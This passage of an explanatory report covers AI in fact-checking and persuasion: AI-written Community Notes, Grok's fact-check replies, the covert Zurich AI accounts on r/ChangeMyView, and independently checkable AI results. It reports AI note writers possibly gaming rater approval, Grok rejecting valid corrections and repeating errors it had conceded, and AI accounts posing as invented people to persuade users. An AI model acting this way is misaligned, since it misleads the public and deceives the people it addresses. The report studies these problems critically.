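| Purnell | Approved, among notes that reached a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Purnell | Median time to a verdict | 6.0 hours | 6.3 hours |
| Li and Bakker | Shown to everyone | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Li and Bakker | Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Li and Bakker | Helpfulness score from people who rated every note on a post | 0.21 | 0.18 |

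Purnell's comparison favors AI partly because AI writers work from posts that users have already flagged, while people write about anything. Li and Bakker's display rates favor people because AI writers had to wait for those flags, and the algorithm lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. When Li and Bakker kept only the people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes did slightly better. In the full data, politically central raters were about 10 percentage points more favorable to AI notes than to human notes, and this gap shrank toward both extremes, especially on the right.

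AI has increased the supply of notes more than it has sped up verdicts. Miller and colleagues report that X shows 86% more notes a day than before AI writers arrived. X's own AI writer produced 52% of the notes shown in June 2026, and it was first on 60% of the posts where another writer also proposed a note. But each note still waits for people to rate it, and Purnell found no significant difference in how long AI and human notes waited.

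Evidence about accuracy is much scarcer. Miller and colleagues cite a study that found 97% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, but that study predates the AI writers. Purnell's figures imply that raters marked the note incorrect in about 10% of ratings of AI notes, compared with 11% for human notes. The most common complaint about AI notes was that the post didn't need a note.

Raters catch some errors. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes an AI-written note that wrongly dated a video of a large protest in Boston to 2017. The video was from the previous month. Raters never approved the note, but screenshots of the draft spread anyway, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted.

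Raters' approval could become a worse guide to accuracy as AI writers are trained to win it. X trains one of its writing models on notes that people found helpful, filters drafts with models that predict approval, and deletes notes with poor early ratings. This resembles the training that led to judge hacking in experiments. Hacking should be harder here because notes have to satisfy people with opposing views, who can also open the sources. But a neutral, well-sourced note that misstates its source might still satisfy both sides. Approval rates could rise despite such errors, so someone would have to check the accuracy of displayed notes independently.

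Many of the notes also come from a few sources. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. If their models make the same mistakes, volunteers will have fewer competing notes to compare.

In February 2026 X added a format for Community Notes in which its chatbot, Grok, drafts a note, volunteers criticize it, and Grok revises it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter et al., 2026) examined 19,146 versions of such notes. Grok was most likely to adopt suggestions that corrected facts or added context, and it rarely adopted opinions about whether a post deserved a note. Helpfulness scores rose most after suggestions that challenged a draft's main claim. Human objections therefore seem to improve the notes, though this result comes from only 285 revisions.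 X still showed these notes less often than notes written by people alone or AI alone, partly because few volunteers took part.

### Asking Grok whether a post is true

Users can also tag Grok in a reply and get a public answer within seconds, without waiting for raters to agree. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) sampled such requests from January and February 2026. Of the 29,294 posts that users questioned, 3.3% displayed a community note. Grok gave about thirty answers for every post with a displayed note.

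Of the questioned posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% to be true. Community Notes cannot correct people who wrongly doubt a true post, because X displays only notes that call a post misleading. Volunteers wrote 2,981 notes confirming questioned posts, and X displayed none of them.

Grok agrees with professional fact-checkers little more than half the time, but the fact-checkers often disagree with each other too. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) found that Grok agreed with fact-checkers on 54.5% of ratings for a sample of 100 posts, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other on 64.0%. Wack and Warren cite newer figures from the same research, based on 188 posts, of 57.9% for Grok and 59.3% among the fact-checkers. By the newer figures, Grok looks about as reliable as another professional, and the professionals' verdicts are a poor standard for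 judging accuracy on contested posts.

In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But when participants knew a fact-check came from Grok, Republicans and Democrats responded differently. On X, Republicans are more likely to ask Grok, and Democrats are more likely to ask a rival chatbot, Perplexity. If this continues, the two parties may come to rely on different chatbots to settle factual disputes.

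Grok may also be drawing effort away from Community Notes. A working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, described in Indicator, projected how much people would have used Community Notes if Grok had never joined X. The actual numbers of requests, notes and ratings were all lower than projected. Other changes at the time could have contributed, and they are hard to rule out because no part of X was without Grok for comparison.

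### What happens when users dispute the answer

In the summer of 2025, Grok repeatedly misidentified photographs of hungry children in Gaza. It said that an August 2025 picture of a nine-year-old girl in Gaza showed a child in Yemen in 2018. Al-Monitor (2025) reports that when users challenged this, Grok replied that it relied on verified sources. It eventually admitted the error, then repeated it the next day. AAP's *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo* documents the same sequence with another picture. Grok conceded on July 28 that the photograph was recent and from Gaza, but denied this again about 30 hours later.

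One would expect this of a system whose corrections last only as long as the conversation. The initial refusals to accept correction are a separate failure. According to The National (2025), when users explained why Grok was wrong about one set of pictures, it insisted that it was "committed to facts, not any agenda". It apologized only after the files' metadata and other sources had confirmed where the pictures came from.

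By then the error had spread. Hundreds of people reposted Grok's answer, and DW found that users had flooded a post by Senator Bernie Sanders with it. Each repetition looked like another person's judgment but added no evidence, as in an information cascade. But *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026), a study of 169,137 exchanges, found that a typical Grok answer got only 44 views, so an error does the most harm when people with an audience copy it.

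Journalists reported these cases because they went badly, so the cases don't show how often Grok rejects a valid objection or accepts a bad one. To estimate those rates, researchers would need a random sample of disputes with known answers.

A chatbot may at least make corrections less hostile. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (2026) compared 50 corrections that people made themselves with 50 that they made by calling on Grok. Personal attacks followed 72% of the corrections people made themselves and none of those made with Grok. People who call on Grok may already argue more politely, and calmer exchanges aren't necessarily more accurate.

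### Undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Anyone who changes their mind awards the persuasive commenter a "delta". In April 2025 the forum's moderators revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments there over about four months.

The researchers tested three kinds of AI comment and reported the results in a short draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* Generic arguments earned a delta 17% of the time. Arguments tailored to the person's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics earned one 18% of the time. Another model had guessed these traits from the person's posting history. Comments from a model trained on comments that had previously won deltas earned one 9% of the time. Ordinary users earned one about 3% of the time.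 The researchers also reported that nobody on the forum had voiced a suspicion that AI wrote the comments.

The moderators objected that nobody had consented and that the forum's rules required people to disclose AI-written comments. Some accounts had invented identities, including a rape survivor, a trauma counselor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers replied that the risk of AI manipulation justified the study, that asking for consent would have made it unworkable, and that they had checked every comment for harm. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied the same kind of persuasion using copies of the forum's posts, without experimenting on its users. The Zurich researchers agreed not to publish their results.

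The comparison with ordinary users is weak because human comments include short replies and late ones that few people read, and because nobody randomly assigned posts to human or AI commenters. The audience was also unusually receptive, since everyone who posts there has asked to hear the other side.

Even a perfect comparison would show little about whether the AI moved people toward the truth. The AI argued against whatever the person had posted, mostly on questions of opinion, and a delta shows that someone changed their mind, whether or not the new view is better. If the AI persuaded 17% of the people who were right and 17% of those who were wrong, its success rate would be the same as that of an AI that persuaded only people who were wrong, but enough of them to make up 17% of the total. The invented identities make the problem worse, because a commenter who describes a personal experience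 is offering evidence, and here that evidence was false.

### Why persuasion hasn't appeared at scale

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI's influence is not visible in politics, where we would expect to see it if AI changes minds easily. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements before the American midterm elections of November 2026. Republicans did about 90% of that spending, yet polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. One campaign had chatbots send text messages to voters, and only 1.7% replied. Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on covert influence campaigns that used its models, in which none of the five had gained a real audience.

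His explanation is that experiments take care of the hardest part of persuasion, getting people to listen. Participants have agreed to spend several minutes reading long replies, whereas most voters ignore the messages they receive. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, makes the same argument and calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He cites an estimate that AI costs between $48 and $75 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, once the cost of reaching people is included. The saving is modest for a technology that can produce arguments almost for free.

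The election results are weaker evidence than the response rate. Polls can be wrong for many reasons, and Republicans might have done worse without the advertisements. Most of the money went to advertisements, while the large effects in experiments came from conversations. OpenAI's report covers only the operations that OpenAI detected.

The response rate fits the idea that AI conversations work on the few who take part. Suppose a campaign texts 100,000 voters, 1,700 reply, and each of them moves 10 points, as in a typical experiment. The average shift across all 100,000 would be 0.17 points, far too small for a poll to detect.

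Linch (2026), a writer at the research organization Forethought, agrees in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that AI probably doesn't outperform professionals outside the lab, but warns that this is surprisingly hard to know. Linch counts capturing attention and building relationships as parts of persuasion, so AI could improve at the skills that now hold it back. Linch doubts that these limits will last, arguing in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* that AI's influence is within the human range today but could soon exceed it.

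Attention is also less scarce when people start the conversation themselves, because someone who asks whether a post is true is already willing to listen. Users sent Grok and Perplexity more than 1.5 million requests for fact-checks in about eight months of 2025. AI may therefore influence more people by answering their questions than by campaigning, but Tadepalli's evidence mostly concerns campaigning. Corrections also depend on people starting the conversation, since a chatbot that could argue people out of a conspiracy theory will help few of them if they never raise the subject.

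### Disputes that an external check settles

*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* points out that using AI to police misinformation is circular. To check that the AI flags the right claims, its designers must know which claims are false, and for that they need a method they already trust. The paper's answer, partly inspired by Mill, is to have many human intermediaries contest each other's claims. For some questions there is a more direct way out, because anyone can test the answer.

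The 1939 Jacobian conjecture is about formulas that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. One example turns (*x*, *y*) into (*x* + *y*², *y*). Subtracting the square of the second number from the first undoes this. The Jacobian determinant, a quantity calculated from the formulas' rates of change, equals 1 everywhere in this example. The conjecture was that whenever the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, formulas of the same kind can undo the change.

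By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false for three or more variables. A reader can check such a counterexample by calculating its Jacobian determinant and then finding two different inputs that give the same output, which means the map has no inverse. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that it is extremely quick to verify, though a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

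Several mathematicians had earlier announced proofs of the conjecture that persuaded them and sometimes their reviewers, until someone found a mistake. A skeptic can check the counterexample without following how Fable found it or trusting the company that built Fable. The quality of the explanation doesn't affect whether the determinant is right.

The other case is a historical dispute over the "seed" numbers behind widely used American standards for elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects internet connections. The National Security Agency supplied the seeds without explanation, and some people suspected it had chosen them to create a secret weakness. An agency employee had recalled that they came from a joke phrase, and searchers spent years trying to find it. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, that a Claude model had found the answer in under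 half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that took its starting value from the clock.

Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result. Anyone can do the same by running the generator from the right starting time and comparing its output with the published seeds. Each seed is 160 bits long, so someone who tried a billion starting times would have only about a one in 2¹³⁰ chance of matching one by luck. A sincere recollection had misled people, and debating the employee's honesty could not have settled the matter as firmly as this check did.

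In both cases, people who run the check will almost always accept a right answer and reject a wrong one, whatever they believed before. Most people will never run it, but they rely on a test that any doubter can repeat, and one failed repetition would reopen the question.

The check settles only the claim it tests. Knowing where the seeds came from makes a deliberate weakness in the curves much less plausible, but doesn't rule one out. People also have to use the check. The Gaza photographs' metadata established where they came from, and people who looked at it could correct their mistake, but those who asked Grok the next day could still get the wrong answer.
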